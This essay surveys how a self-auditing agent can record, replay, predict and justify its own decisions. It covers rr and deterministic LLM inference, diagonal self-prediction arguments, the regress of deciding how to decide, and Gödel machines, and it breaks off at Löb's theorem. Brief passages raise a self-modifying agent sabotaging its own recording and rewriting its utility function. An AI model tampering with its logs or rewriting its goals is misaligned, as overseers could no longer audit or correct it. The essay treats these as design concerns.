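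Programmers use this method to find bugs. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe rr, a tool they developed for programmers at Mozilla. It records everything that enters a program from outside and any source of chance within it, and the processor redoes the rest during replay. If the original program read a file, for example, rr supplies the recorded contents instead of opening the file again. On important applications that do little work in parallel, recording and replay slowed the programs by less than a factor of two. Highly parallel programs slow down much more, because rr runs only one thread at a time to control the order of events.

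A recorder can store minimal data because a replay can produce details that were not saved. *Efficient and Deterministic Record & Replay for Actor Languages* (2018) applies this idea, which Felgentreff and colleagues named "record and refine", to programs made of separate parts that exchange messages. The recorder saves outside inputs and the order of the messages, and a debugger gets everything else during the replay.

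Replaying the run also reproduces the nightly auditor's calculations, because they are part of it. If a new auditor examines the replay, the company can reconstruct that examination too, as long as it keeps the new auditor's code and settings. The new auditor's main input is the record the company already has, so each level adds only a little storage, and the company doesn't need a separate record of the logging process. The regress of records is therefore harmless for a deterministic agent, which can answer a question about any one level without first completing a record of all of them.

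Replay has practical drawbacks. Recording can change a program's timing and therefore its behaviour, which programmers call the probe effect. The agent also can't wait until something goes wrong to start recording, since the next run may differ. *Execution replay and debugging* points out that the only way to guarantee a correct replay of a faulty run is to record all the time. Starting the replay from a recent checkpoint saves time and space, but the original mistake may have happened before the checkpoint. The rr developers assume that a program won't try to sabotage its own recording. An agent that can rewrite itself might break that assumption, so the recorder should probably be outside the part the agent can change.

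A replay also shows only what happened. To find out what would have happened under a different rule, the company has to change the code and run it on the old inputs. That worked when the company switched off the auditors, because the vans kept to the same roads. If the change had sent them down other roads, the record would have had no travel times for those trips.

Large language models seem to be a hard case, since they often answer the same question differently. Part of the variation comes from deliberate random sampling, but answers can differ even without it. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the number of requests a server processes together in a batch varies with its load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers.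 Because the computer rounds as it adds, the totals can differ slightly, so other users' requests in the same batch are in effect another input.

LMSYS fixed the order of the additions in the model's calculations and generated the random choices from a stored seed, so that the same inputs and seed always gave the same output. In one test on a small model, 50 trials in the normal mode produced 18 different outputs, and 50 in the deterministic mode produced one. The method slowed the two faster versions of the software by an average of 34.35%, and at that time it covered only some kinds of model. It makes a complete replay of a model's processing possible, but a replay doesn't show whether the model's own account of its reasoning matches that processing.

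### The agent that does the opposite

An agent can replay a past decision because the inputs were recorded. Before a decision, some of the inputs usually don't exist yet. The nightly auditor can't work out tomorrow's correction tonight because it has no data on tomorrow's traffic. Most everyday failures to predict oneself probably also come from missing inputs.

But even an agent that has every input faces a further limit. Imagine a program, the forecaster, that takes the code and inputs of any agent choosing between a main road and a side road. It always correctly reports which road the agent will take, or that the agent will never decide. The following argument shows that no such program can exist.

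1. Write an agent called Contrary, which starts by running the forecaster on Contrary's own code and inputs. Kleene's theorem guarantees that Contrary can have its own code.
2. If the forecaster's answer is "main road", Contrary takes the side road. If the answer is "side road" or "no decision", Contrary takes the main road.
3. By assumption, the forecaster always finishes, so Contrary always gets an answer and always makes a choice.
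4. Whatever the answer was, Contrary does something else, so the forecaster was wrong about Contrary.
5. This contradicts the assumption that the forecaster is always right.

This is a diagonal argument, and it doesn't involve chance, because Contrary's code determines which road it takes. A forecaster that tries to simulate Contrary never reaches an answer, because Contrary runs the forecaster, which simulates Contrary again, and so on. A forecaster can avoid mistakes only by sometimes failing to answer.

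*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) uses an agent of the same kind, which acts to falsify predictions about itself, and connects the result to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. It concludes that because no algorithm can always predict an agent's behaviour, the behaviour may look random even when it is not.

### Predictions that people hear about

Contrary works out the prediction for itself, but in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* the brain researcher Donald MacKay considers what happens when somebody else tells you the prediction. Suppose you are about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast, and an observer who knows the complete state of your brain offers you a forecast. Reading it changes your brain, so you are no longer in the state the forecast was based on. If the observer tries to allow for this change,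 he must also allow for the effects of allowing for it, and so on in what MacKay calls an "endless regression".

MacKay uses this to separate voluntary actions from involuntary ones. Someone about to sneeze can't stop a sneeze at an advanced stage because they hear it predicted, but someone who hears a prediction about their breakfast can still choose whether to follow it. He thinks this holds even if the brain is completely deterministic, and he accepts that in that case an observer who kept the prediction to themselves could predict the choice correctly.

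In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) considers a scientist who describes how fast you are breathing. Reading the description may change your breathing, but the scientist can calculate the effect and find a description that will be correct once you have read it. MacKay argues that this is impossible for the part of your brain that takes in the description. Believing the description would make it out of date, so you would be wrong to believe it, even though the scientist would be right to believe it if he kept it to himself. MacKay calls such a description "logically indeterminate" for you.

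MacKay's argument proves less than he claims, at least for the breakfast choice. The observer can make only two announcements, so he doesn't have to trace an endless series of effects. He can work out how you would react to each announcement and check whether either would come true.

| Your choice if he announces porridge | Your choice if he announces prunes | Announcements that would come true |
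|---|---|---|
| Porridge | Porridge | Porridge |
| Prunes | Prunes | Prunes |
| Porridge | Prunes | Either |
| Prunes | Porridge | Neither |

Only the last pattern, Contrary's, makes a true announcement impossible. In the other cases, as with breathing, there is a fixed point, a prediction that stays true after the person hears it. For example, someone who loves porridge may hear that she will choose it and still choose it.

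MacKay could reply that she still had the power to choose prunes, and that a person who is sneezing has no such power. That seems right, but then the power makes her choice voluntary, and the failure of predictions is only a sign of that power. Most people would still call her choice voluntary if she had never wanted to defy the observer.

### Lloyd's two results

In *A Turing test for free will* (2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd argues that limits of this kind explain why people feel free. He models a decider as a program that receives a problem and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. An argument like the one about Contrary shows that no general method can work out, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and what it will be. Some decisions are predictable, but no general method can determine in advance which ones.

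People rarely deliberate forever, so Lloyd adds a second result about deciders with a deadline. If a decider hasn't answered after a set number of steps, T, that counts as a no. One can now, in principle, predict its answer by running it for T steps. The question is whether any general method can always predict the deciders' answers as quickly as they reach them.

To see why not, suppose we list all the deciders that answer within the deadline and number the problems in the same way. The list might start like this.

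| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | no |
| Opposite of the diagonal | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses decider 1's answer to problem 1, decider 2's answer to problem 2, and so on, so it differs from every decider on the list in at least one place. If a general method could predict every answer within the deadline, a program could use it to produce the last row within the deadline too, by reversing the answers on the diagonal. That program would then be on the list, and it would have to give the opposite of its own answer to the problem with its number. This is impossible, so any general method must take longer than T steps in some cases. The deadline in the proof grows with the length of the decider's code and of the problem, but the reasoning is the same.

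Lloyd applies this to a decider that can simulate other deciders, including itself. He concludes that such introspection is less efficient than simply deciding, or in his words, "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself."

### What the proofs leave open

That slogan is stronger than Lloyd's proof. He proves that no single method predicts every decider as quickly as the decider decides, but not that each decider is hard to predict, even for itself.

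Suppose an agent adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, one at a time, and takes the main road if the total is even. Its deliberation takes about a million steps. If the agent also knows that the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2, it can work out in a few steps that the total is 500,000,500,000, which is even, and predict that it will take the main road. It can then confirm the prediction by doing the full addition. An agent might also predict its choice from records showing that it has always made the same choice in a certain situation. That prediction takes almost no computation, but it may be wrong.

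For every forecaster, there is an agent that it gets wrong or can't give an answer about, but it doesn't follow that every forecaster gets the same agent wrong. A second forecaster could predict Contrary correctly by running the first forecaster on it and reversing the answer, because Contrary reacts only to the first.

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that the choices of a person who wants above all not to be predictable are unpredictable in principle. Even if nobody tells her the prediction, she can repeat the predictor's calculation and do the opposite. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven had mistakenly assumed, without saying so, that she and the predictor can both do enough calculation to finish. The amount each needs depends on how much the other does.

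For example, suppose the predictor needs at least 10 more steps than the avoider uses, and the avoider needs at least 1 more step than the predictor uses. A predictor with 1,010 steps can predict an avoider with 1,000, and an avoider with 1,011 steps can escape that predictor. Each can succeed against an opponent with a fixed number of steps, but no pair of step limits lets both finish. Scriven could give the avoider unlimited time, but if the predictor also had unlimited time, neither would ever finish. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some avoider it can't predict, but deny that this makes any avoider unpredictable in principle.

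This means that no general method lets a self-auditing agent predict what every possible version of itself would decide. It may still be able to predict what its current version will decide, especially if its designers kept that version simple.

### Is being unpredictable to oneself a kind of freedom?

Lloyd ends with a test that a decider gives to itself. It consists of four questions.

1. Am I a decider?
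2. Do I reach my decisions by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat is a decider but can't simulate itself, so it fails the test. A phone's operating system might pass, since it allocates memory and computing time to itself as well as to other programs, and generally has to run its algorithms to determine its decisions. Lloyd says that passing doesn't require consciousness.

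The last question is ambiguous. If it is about all of a decider's decisions, the theorems support answering no. If it is about some of them, the agent that adds up numbers could honestly answer yes. Lloyd recognises that a trivial program could have the answers "yes, yes, yes, no" built in. He designed the test to show whether a decider believes it is free, not whether it is. He thinks compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, and their opponents can take them to explain an illusion.

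One of Lloyd's own stories raises a difficulty for his explanation of the feeling of freedom. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew every time he would. He felt free even though he could have predicted his choice himself from a list of his past lunches. Perhaps people feel free because they haven't finished deliberating, in which case the feeling doesn't depend on any theorem about what is computable.

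The story also shows that limits on self-prediction don't stop other people from predicting us. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Alice writes down what Bob will do and seals it in an envelope that he opens only afterwards, so he can't defy the prediction. If she could do this reliably, it would probably change his view of himself as much as hearing the predictions in advance would.

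Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, argue that Bob's freedom doesn't depend on whether Alice finishes her calculation before or after he acts. In their example, scientists scan a cook named John and his apartment in the evening, and a computer locked in a safe simulates what he will make for breakfast. John thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The computer gets the same result, either half an hour before breakfast or some time after it. If a correct result before breakfast would threaten John's freedom, the same result from the same data should threaten it after breakfast too. The speed of the prediction, which is the subject of Lloyd's second theorem, therefore makes no difference to whether John is free.

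That seems decisive against treating self-unpredictability as freedom, and simpler cases support this. Contrary is only a few lines of code added to a forecaster, and defying that forecaster hardly makes it free. Someone who knows in advance that she will refuse a bribe is no less free when she refuses it. Krumm and Müller cite a similar objection from Selmer Bringsjord. The scientist Stephen Wolfram had traced the apparent freedom of the will to computations that have no shortcut, and Bringsjord answered that a will that appears free may not be.

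Krumm and Müller suggest asking what the computer in the safe has to do to get the right answer. If it can predict the omelette without representing anything like John's memory of his wife, he might reasonably worry that the memory had nothing to do with his choice. If every successful simulation has to include the memory, they think we can call John the source of the decision, because the computer has in effect run another copy of him. They conjecture that a machine able to reproduce the results of any program will usually have to go through that program's steps. Textbook designs for such machines do work this way, but Krumm and Müller have not proved the general claim. Even if it is true, being the source in this sense does not free John from the causes of his memory.

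## When it is rational to stop deliberating about deliberation

Auditing decisions takes effort, and so does deciding well how much auditing to do. The statistician Leonard Savage raised a version of this problem in 1967, using the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under expected utility theory, a person should choose the option with the best average result, weighted by probability, and act on everything that follows from what they know. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the bettor would have to work it out, even if the work cost more than she could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

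### An audit that costs more than it saves

Suppose the courier company can add auditors one level at a time, and each costs 3 dollars a night. The first saves 100 dollars a night in late deliveries. The second catches some of the first one's mistakes and saves another 20 dollars, the third saves 4 dollars, and the fourth saves 80 cents.

| Level | Saving | Cost | Net gain from this level | Total net gain |
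|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 3.00 | 97.00 | 97.00 |
| 2 | 20.00 | 3.00 | 17.00 | 114.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 115.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.00 | −2.20 | 112.80 |

The third auditor is the last one worth running. Another level would always save something, but even infinitely many levels would save only 125 dollars in total, while their cost would grow without limit. The regress is therefore harmless for anyone who knows these figures.

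But the company has to estimate these figures. Suppose it costs 50 cents to estimate what one level would save, and the company makes new estimates every night. It has to estimate four levels, because it learns that it should stop only from the fourth estimate. The estimates cost 2 dollars in all, which reduces the total from 115 dollars to 113. A company that runs two auditors out of habit and estimates nothing makes 114 dollars, so the careful company does worse than one with a slightly wrong rule. The careful company could first investigate whether the estimates are worth making, but that would take more deliberation.

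The example also depends on savings that shrink quickly from one level to the next. If every level saved 4 dollars and cost 3, adding another auditor would always be an improvement, and a company that made every such improvement would never send out a van. If the first three levels instead saved 100, 2 and 50 dollars, the second auditor wouldn't be worth its cost alone, but the second and third together would save 52 dollars for 6. A company that stopped at the first level that cost more than it saved would miss this. Auditors that miss the same errors may add cost without saving anything.

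### What a calculation is worth

A calculation can improve a decision only if it might change the choice. Suppose the route chooser predicts 30 minutes for the main road and 33 for the side road. A more detailed calculation has a one in four chance of showing that the side road takes 24 minutes, and otherwise it will show 36. These results average 33, as they should, since a program that expected a different average ought to change its prediction now. Without the calculation, the van takes the main road and needs 30 minutes. With it, the van takes the side road a quarter of the time, and the average falls to

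¼ × 24 + ¾ × 30 = 28.5 minutes.

The calculation saves 1.5 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it delays the van by 1 minute but not if the delay is 2 minutes. If it could only change the estimated time for the side road to somewhere between 31 and 35 minutes, it would be worthless, however accurate it was.

Statisticians first used this reasoning to decide whether an experiment was worth its cost. In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) credits the statistician I. J. Good with recognizing that it applies equally to thinking. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made it a principle for designing programs, defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the program's choice minus the loss from the time spent. A program that follows this principle stops when no available computation has a positive value. Under standard assumptions, free information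 never makes a choice worse on average, so the loss from the time spent is such a program's only reason to stop.

Sometimes it is also worth thinking about how to think. Icard adapts a case from the philosopher Ian Hacking in which a scientist must tell the authorities whether a road will be icy. The chance of ice is one half. A warning is worth 15 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong, and an all-clear is worth 10 or −25. An exact calculation subtracts 2.5 from this value and is right 90% of the time when it finishes, but there is a 60% chance that it never will. A simulation also subtracts 2.5, but it always finishes and is right 75% of the time. The scientist can first find out whether the exact calculation would finish, which subtracts 1.

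| Strategy | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Issue a warning at once | −2.50 |
| Try the exact calculation, then report | −0.40 |
| Run the simulation, then report | 1.25 |
| Find out whether the exact calculation would finish, then use it or the simulation | 2.35 |

The last strategy includes a step of deliberation about deliberation, and even after the cost of that step, its total is 1.10 higher than that of simulating at once. The totals here follow from Icard's probabilities and costs. The dissertation gives −1.125 and 0.825 for the last two rows because of arithmetic errors, but the last strategy is the best on either set of figures.

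The table leaves out the time it takes to draw up the table. The scientist may be right to ignore that time here, but Icard points out that ignoring it could be a mistake in other examples, and he wants a theory of when it is safe. Russell and Wefald used simplifications to reduce the time spent evaluating computations. In the simplest version of their method, the program values each computation as if it would have to act immediately afterwards. This makes the rule quick to apply, but the program would stop too early in a case like the savings of 100, 2 and 50. The rule also uses the program's probabilities for what each computation will show without checking them.

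### Lipman's endless series of options

The regress troubled economists for a related reason. Some had explained people's imperfect choices by saying that finding the best action takes time and effort, so people use the method of deciding that is best once that time and effort are counted. But if people can't choose actions perfectly, it seems odd to assume that they choose methods perfectly. Lipman (1991) offers a mathematical answer in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*.

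In one of Lipman's examples, a person can take 100 dollars or choose an option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars if it isn't. She can see the number, and arithmetic determines whether it is prime, but she may not know the answer. Lipman therefore describes her as uncertain between two states of the world, even though one of them is logically impossible. She rules out states by computing. He then builds up a list of her options.

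1. The first set, D₀, contains the two actions. Her perception of them consists of the states she considers possible and the value she gives each action in each state.
2. The next set, D₁, adds procedures for choosing between the actions, such as testing whether the number is prime. She may not know how long the test would take, so the model needs more states to represent this new uncertainty.
3. D₂ adds ways to reduce that uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms. She may be unsure about the book as well.
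4. The series continues in the same way through every finite level.

Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set of options that the next step of the regress leaves unchanged. This set would contain every way the agent has of reducing her uncertainty, and the states would represent all her uncertainty about those options.

The finite levels together usually do not include every procedure. A procedure might start with a computation about the states at level 0, then do one about level 1, then level 2, and so on without end. No finite level contains this procedure, because it uses all of them. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the finite ones, then another after that, and continues. Mathematicians call such a series transfinite.

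He proves that a long enough series reaches a fixed point. A procedure can lead to only so many different sequences of computations and results, and he assumes that one computation can draw on only so many of the sets of states. If the series is long enough compared with both limits, no procedure can draw on levels all the way to the top. Every procedure then appears somewhere below the top, and the next step adds nothing. In his notation, there is a level α at which

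D_α = D(S_α),

where S_α is the set of states at that level and D(S_α) contains every procedure that she could build to learn about them.

Without a limit on what a computation can reveal, there would be no fixed point, because the possible computations would always outnumber the states meant to describe the agent's uncertainty about them. Stricter limits make the transfinite levels unnecessary. It is enough that each computation has a finite number of possible results and draws on a fixed finite number of sets of states, and that each procedure has a maximum number of steps. These limits seem reasonable for a computer that has to finish overnight.

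At the fixed point, asking how to choose among her options no longer leads to a higher level, because her options already include every way of thinking about the choice. If she perceives taking the 100 dollars as best, she also perceives it as better than testing the number or buying the book. Lipman asks why she would then do anything else. He concludes that economists can consistently describe her as both limited in her reasoning and choosing the option she perceives as best.

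The agent doesn't have to think through the infinite series herself, because the economist constructs it to describe her. But the model assumes that she has some intuitive view of every option, that this view stays the same as the economist adds more options, and that she acts on it. Lipman doesn't explain where the view comes from. He expects it to depend on how a problem is presented, since someone with 45,000 strategies is more likely to notice that the second is better than the first than that the 20,000th is. He also observes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so she never resolves all the uncertainty she faces.

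Lipman's result shows that the idea of a limited agent making an optimal choice is coherent, but it doesn't provide a rule for when to stop. An agent that wrongly perceives every further audit as a waste of time will stop at once, and under the model this is its best perceived option, even though the perception is unjustified.

### Must the agent know that it should stop?

In daily life people stop asking how to decide after a few steps at most. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, asks what makes it rational to stop there. On Lin's account, an agent may stop once further deliberation no longer obviously dominates one of the acts already available, meaning that it isn't plainly better than that act. The agent therefore doesn't have to prove that stopping is best.

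If an agent had to judge that it was rational to stop deliberating before it could stop, it could never stop. It would have to deliberate to reach that judgment, and it could stop this second deliberation only after making a further judgment, and so on. The regress is vicious because the agent can't complete the first judgment without completing all the others.

Internalists think that what is rational for an agent depends on what the agent can tell, but they don't have to require the agent to deliberate about whether to stop. They can require only that the agent has a reason to stop and could give it if the matter came up. In Frankfurt's example, a person checking a sum has such a reason once she has no doubts left.

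Externalists hold that stopping only has to be rational, whether or not the agent has judged it to be. Suppose the courier company runs three auditors because the software came with three. It stops at the right level, although nobody at the company has judged that it should. The same would be true of a company that rolled a die and got a three, so externalists need to add that the agent must stop where it does for a suitable reason. Perhaps the software's makers chose three because that number worked well for similar companies, and would have chosen two if auditors had cost more.

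Externalism avoids the regress more easily than internalism, but an agent can't follow the rule "stop when stopping is in fact rational" unless it has some way to tell when that is. Lin's condition seems to fall between the two positions. What is obvious depends on what the agent can see, as internalists want, but the agent doesn't have to judge separately that the condition holds.

However, less is obvious to a worse reasoner. In the bridge case, nothing in the final mean error made a further audit look better than sending out the vans, so under Lin's condition the program could have stopped while all its predictions were bad. The condition also doesn't justify the agent's sense of what is obvious, and if the agent had to audit that too, the regress would start again.

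### Good methods and bad choices

The rule of running two auditors out of habit took little effort and did well, but it left out an auditor worth having. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) connects such cases with the regress. In its main example, someone looks for a hotel that costs less than 150 dollars, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and serves breakfast. She books the first one that qualifies, a method called satisficing, which saves her a lot of effort. But she may reject an excellent hotel for 100 dollars because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Her booking seems irrational even though her method seems rational. The economist Frank Knight concluded that it can be rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, which sounds like a contradiction.

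According to Thorstad, a solution to the regress should identify which decision problem the agent faces, out of the endless series of problems about how to decide. It should also show that this problem usually has a rational answer. The problem must be one that a limited agent could plausibly face.

On one common strategy, an act is rational if it results from a rational method. Thorstad calls this strategy indirection and counts uses of Lipman's model as examples of it. On this view, if the best option at the model's fixed point is to choose a hotel by satisficing, the resulting booking is rational too. Thorstad doubts that problems with transfinitely many levels have much to do with limited agents. That objection counts less against Lipman, who introduced the levels to predict behaviour, than against anyone who uses them to judge it.

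Thorstad also discusses theorems by the economist Philippe Mongin, who looked for an action that rational deliberation would eventually lead to from every level above a certain point. Mongin found such an action only where the agent's method gives the same answer whatever the facts are, which means the agent stops the regress by ignoring the evidence.

Thorstad's main objection to indirection uses a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball. Many intelligent people use a quick method and answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. There is evidence that people sense the risk of a mistake, but overriding every quick method as a precaution would take a lot of effort. So letting the quick method run may have been rational, even though it was a poor method for this puzzle and gave the wrong answer. A defender of indirection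 has to excuse the method and the answer as well as the decision to let the method run.

Another strategy is satisficing, which requires a choice only to be good enough. The philosopher Jon Elster held that the agent should at some level stop deliberating and act, and that satisficing makes this rational. Thorstad replies that a satisficer still has to decide what counts as good enough, the order in which to look at options, and when to revise her standard. These are all decisions about how to decide, so the regress continues. He also thinks satisficing is too permissive, since it allows someone selling a house to turn down a higher price, even when accepting it has no drawbacks, just because a lower one was satisfactory.

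Thorstad himself proposes that we judge each level separately, by whether the agent chose the best option at that level. The time and effort spent thinking count when we judge a method, but not when we judge the booking it produced. The hotel guest therefore used a rational method and made an irrational booking. These verdicts don't contradict each other because they concern different things. Similarly, it might have been reasonable for the courier company to adopt a rule that raises the correction factor after three failures, even though the rule led to a bad weight after the bridge closed.

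On this view, an agent faces several decision problems, one for each level at which it can choose. People probably face only the first few. They may decide whether to keep thinking mainly through feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense of difficulty, without forming beliefs about their own methods. Each problem has its own answer, so nobody has to solve the whole series before acting.

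This seems right about how to assess an agent after the fact, but it is less useful to an agent that is still deliberating. Stopping may be the best option at level 2 even if the agent can't work that out, and Thorstad doesn't offer a procedure for doing so. He also takes for granted the probabilities and values that make one option the best.

### Rules that a designer fixes in advance

A program needs such a procedure before it can run. Computer scientists usually supply one by fixing a rule at some level and not letting the program evaluate it. The computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein distinguishes three kinds of bounded rationality in program design, and the designer's fixed rule serves a different purpose in each.

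| Design | What the designer fixes | What the program settles while running | What nobody checks at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate reasoning | A method at level 0 that usually gives good enough answers | The answer | Whether this problem deserved more effort, or less |
| Optimal metareasoning | A rule at level 1 for controlling the method at level 0 | How long to work on each problem | The estimates behind the rule |
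| Bounded optimality | The whole program, chosen as the best one that the machine can run in its environment | Whatever that program computes | Whether the environment is still the one the designer had in mind |

If the route chooser always compared the same ten routes, its reasoning would be approximate. It would spend as much effort on a short trip along an empty road as on a long one in the morning rush.

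Optimal metareasoning often uses anytime algorithms, which can give an answer whenever they are interrupted and tend to give better answers the longer they run. The designer measures in advance how quickly the answers improve. While the algorithm runs, a monitor compares the expected improvement from another second with the value lost by waiting. Only the monitor's rule has to be optimal, and the method it controls can be rough. No second monitor checks how much time the first one uses, so the designer has to make the first one fast enough for that time not to matter.

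Bounded optimality doesn't require a program to reason about its own reasoning. If a program with no auditing does better on the available machine than any program with it, it is the optimal one. But the designer has to search for the best program, and that search is also a deliberation that could go on too long.

The designer has an advantage because the search happens once and the program runs many times. When the courier company estimated the value of its auditors every night, it made 113 dollars a night, less than the 114 it would have made from its habit of running two. If it makes the same four estimates once, for 2 dollars, and then runs three auditors every night, it makes 115 dollars a night. After two nights it has recovered the 2 dollars, and from then on it gains 1 dollar a night over running two auditors.

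The advantage of a fixed rule lasts only as long as the estimates behind it remain correct. After a bridge closes, the third auditor may save 40 dollars a night or nothing, and the company won't know until it makes new estimates. If it makes them every night, it loses that advantage, and if it never makes them, it may run the wrong number of auditors for years. How often to make them is one more decision about how to decide. It comes up less often than the nightly decision, so the company can put more effort into it, or it can pick an interval and accept that it's probably not the best one.

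## Whether an agent can prove that its rewritten self is safe

When the courier program's auditors raised the rush-hour weight, they had no way to check within the program whether the change would help. A much stricter agent could refuse to change anything in itself without a mathematical proof that the change was an improvement. The computer scientist Schmidhuber proposed the best-known design of this kind in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

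### The parts of a Gödel machine

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact symbolic language. Each statement either is an axiom, which is assumed without proof, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, one rule lets us derive "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". Finding a proof can be very hard, but a simple program can check one by comparing each line with the axioms and rules.

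A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and may do it quite badly. For the courier company, this would be the route chooser. The other is a proof searcher, which uses six groups of axioms to look for proofs about the whole machine, including the proof searcher itself.

| Axioms about | What they describe | In the courier program |
|---|---|---|
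| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | The company's computer |
| Rewards | What each outcome is worth and what each calculation costs | The price of a late delivery, and of a second of computing |
| Environment | How the world may respond to the machine | The possible patterns of traffic |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of text | The same |
| Initial state | The machine's own program at the start | The route chooser and the proof searcher |
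| Utility | The quantity that the machine should maximise | Expected profit over the machine's lifetime |

The axioms can include a description of the program that contains them, for the same reason that a program can print its own text. The machine can also read its memory while it runs and add the contents to a proof, along with the time it read them. It can't do this with the counter that shows which instruction comes next, because the counter changes while the machine is reading it. The machine has to work out the counter's value from the code instead.

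The proof searcher can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as one that adds an axiom and one that applies a rule to two earlier lines. None of them can add an invalid line, so the machine doesn't need another process to check the finished proof.

The searcher looks for proofs by running short programs that write them. The designer gives each program a probability, in effect a guess at how promising it is, and the searcher divides its time accordingly. In phase i, a program with probability P may run for 2ⁱ × P steps. If P is 1/8, that is 1 step in phase 3, 2 steps in phase 4 and 128 steps in phase 10. Any program that would find a useful proof eventually gets enough time to do so, but the wait may be enormous if the designer gave it a tiny probability.

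### The theorem that permits a rewrite

The proof searcher also produces candidate rewrites. A candidate can take over only after the searcher has proved what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(keep the present program at time t),

where u is the utility that the machine can expect from then on. The theorem names a time because the machine needs a moment to check the result and make the switch. The candidate may then replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

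A machine that keeps its present program also keeps searching for other rewrites. Suppose a candidate rewrite would speed up the route chooser by deleting the proof searcher, and the company could then expect to earn 900 dollars over the machine's lifetime. The company would earn 800 dollars if the present program never changed, but the program will probably find a better rewrite if it keeps searching, so its expected earnings are 1,000 dollars. The target theorem is therefore false, because it requires 900 to be greater than 1,000, and a machine with true axioms will not make the switch.

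According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent (no contradiction follows from them), any rewrite the machine carries out is worth more than waiting for whatever the search might produce later. His proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already makes this comparison. "Optimal" is therefore relative to the search the machine started with, and the theorem doesn't account for any much better rewrite that this search would never have found.

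The comparison also removes the need for a stack of auditors. The new program may rewrite itself again, and may change how it makes rewrites, but the utility on the left-hand side already includes the effects of all these later changes. One proof therefore covers the route choices, the changes to the route chooser and the changes to the way of making changes. Schmidhuber describes the levels as "collapsed into one". This ends the regress if the machine can find such a proof, but the proof must account for everything the new program might do to itself.

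### What the machine takes as given

A Gödel machine justifies its rewrites using its axioms and utility function. It can rewrite these too, but only if the current ones justify the change. For example, it may adopt a new utility function if it can prove that doing so is better according to the old one.

Consistent axioms can also be false. An axiom stating that every bridge in the city stays open contradicts nothing else in the machine. After a bridge closed, the machine could still validly prove that the best rewrite would send every van across it. The company needs its axioms to be sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, but no proof from the axioms can establish that somebody chose them well.

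Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. He expects limited rewrites to be easier to prove than complete ones. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may quickly prove that leaving now is better than staying and settle the details later. It only has to show which option has the higher utility, without calculating either one.

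He also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. That seems right if the time saved goes to the route chooser. But if the benefit is finding later rewrites sooner, the machine has to prove that those rewrites will be good before it has found them. It can rely only on the fact that the faster searcher will prove each rewrite is an improvement before carrying it out, and it is surprisingly hard for the machine to conclude from this that the rewrites will be improvements.

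### Approving a design without foreseeing its choices

People often have to approve a design in this way. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them good reason to believe its moves would be aimed at winning.

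The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied the same problem for agents that improve themselves. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises the work. If an agent could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, and it calls reasoning that follows the principle Vingean reflection. Standard expected utility theory doesn't satisfy the principle.

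*Vingean Reflection*, a MIRI report by Fallenstein and Soares, reviews research on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base all their behaviour on proofs, but they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available. A general proof can cover infinitely many cases without listing them, which an agent needs if it can't foresee its successor's choices.

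### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a string of symbols, and logicians can code any such string as a number. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers, so PA can express statements about what PA itself proves. □A stands for "PA proves A".

Most mathematicians are confident that what PA proves is true. We might therefore expect PA to prove □A → A, or "if PA proves A, then A", for every statement A. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can't, unless it is inconsistent:

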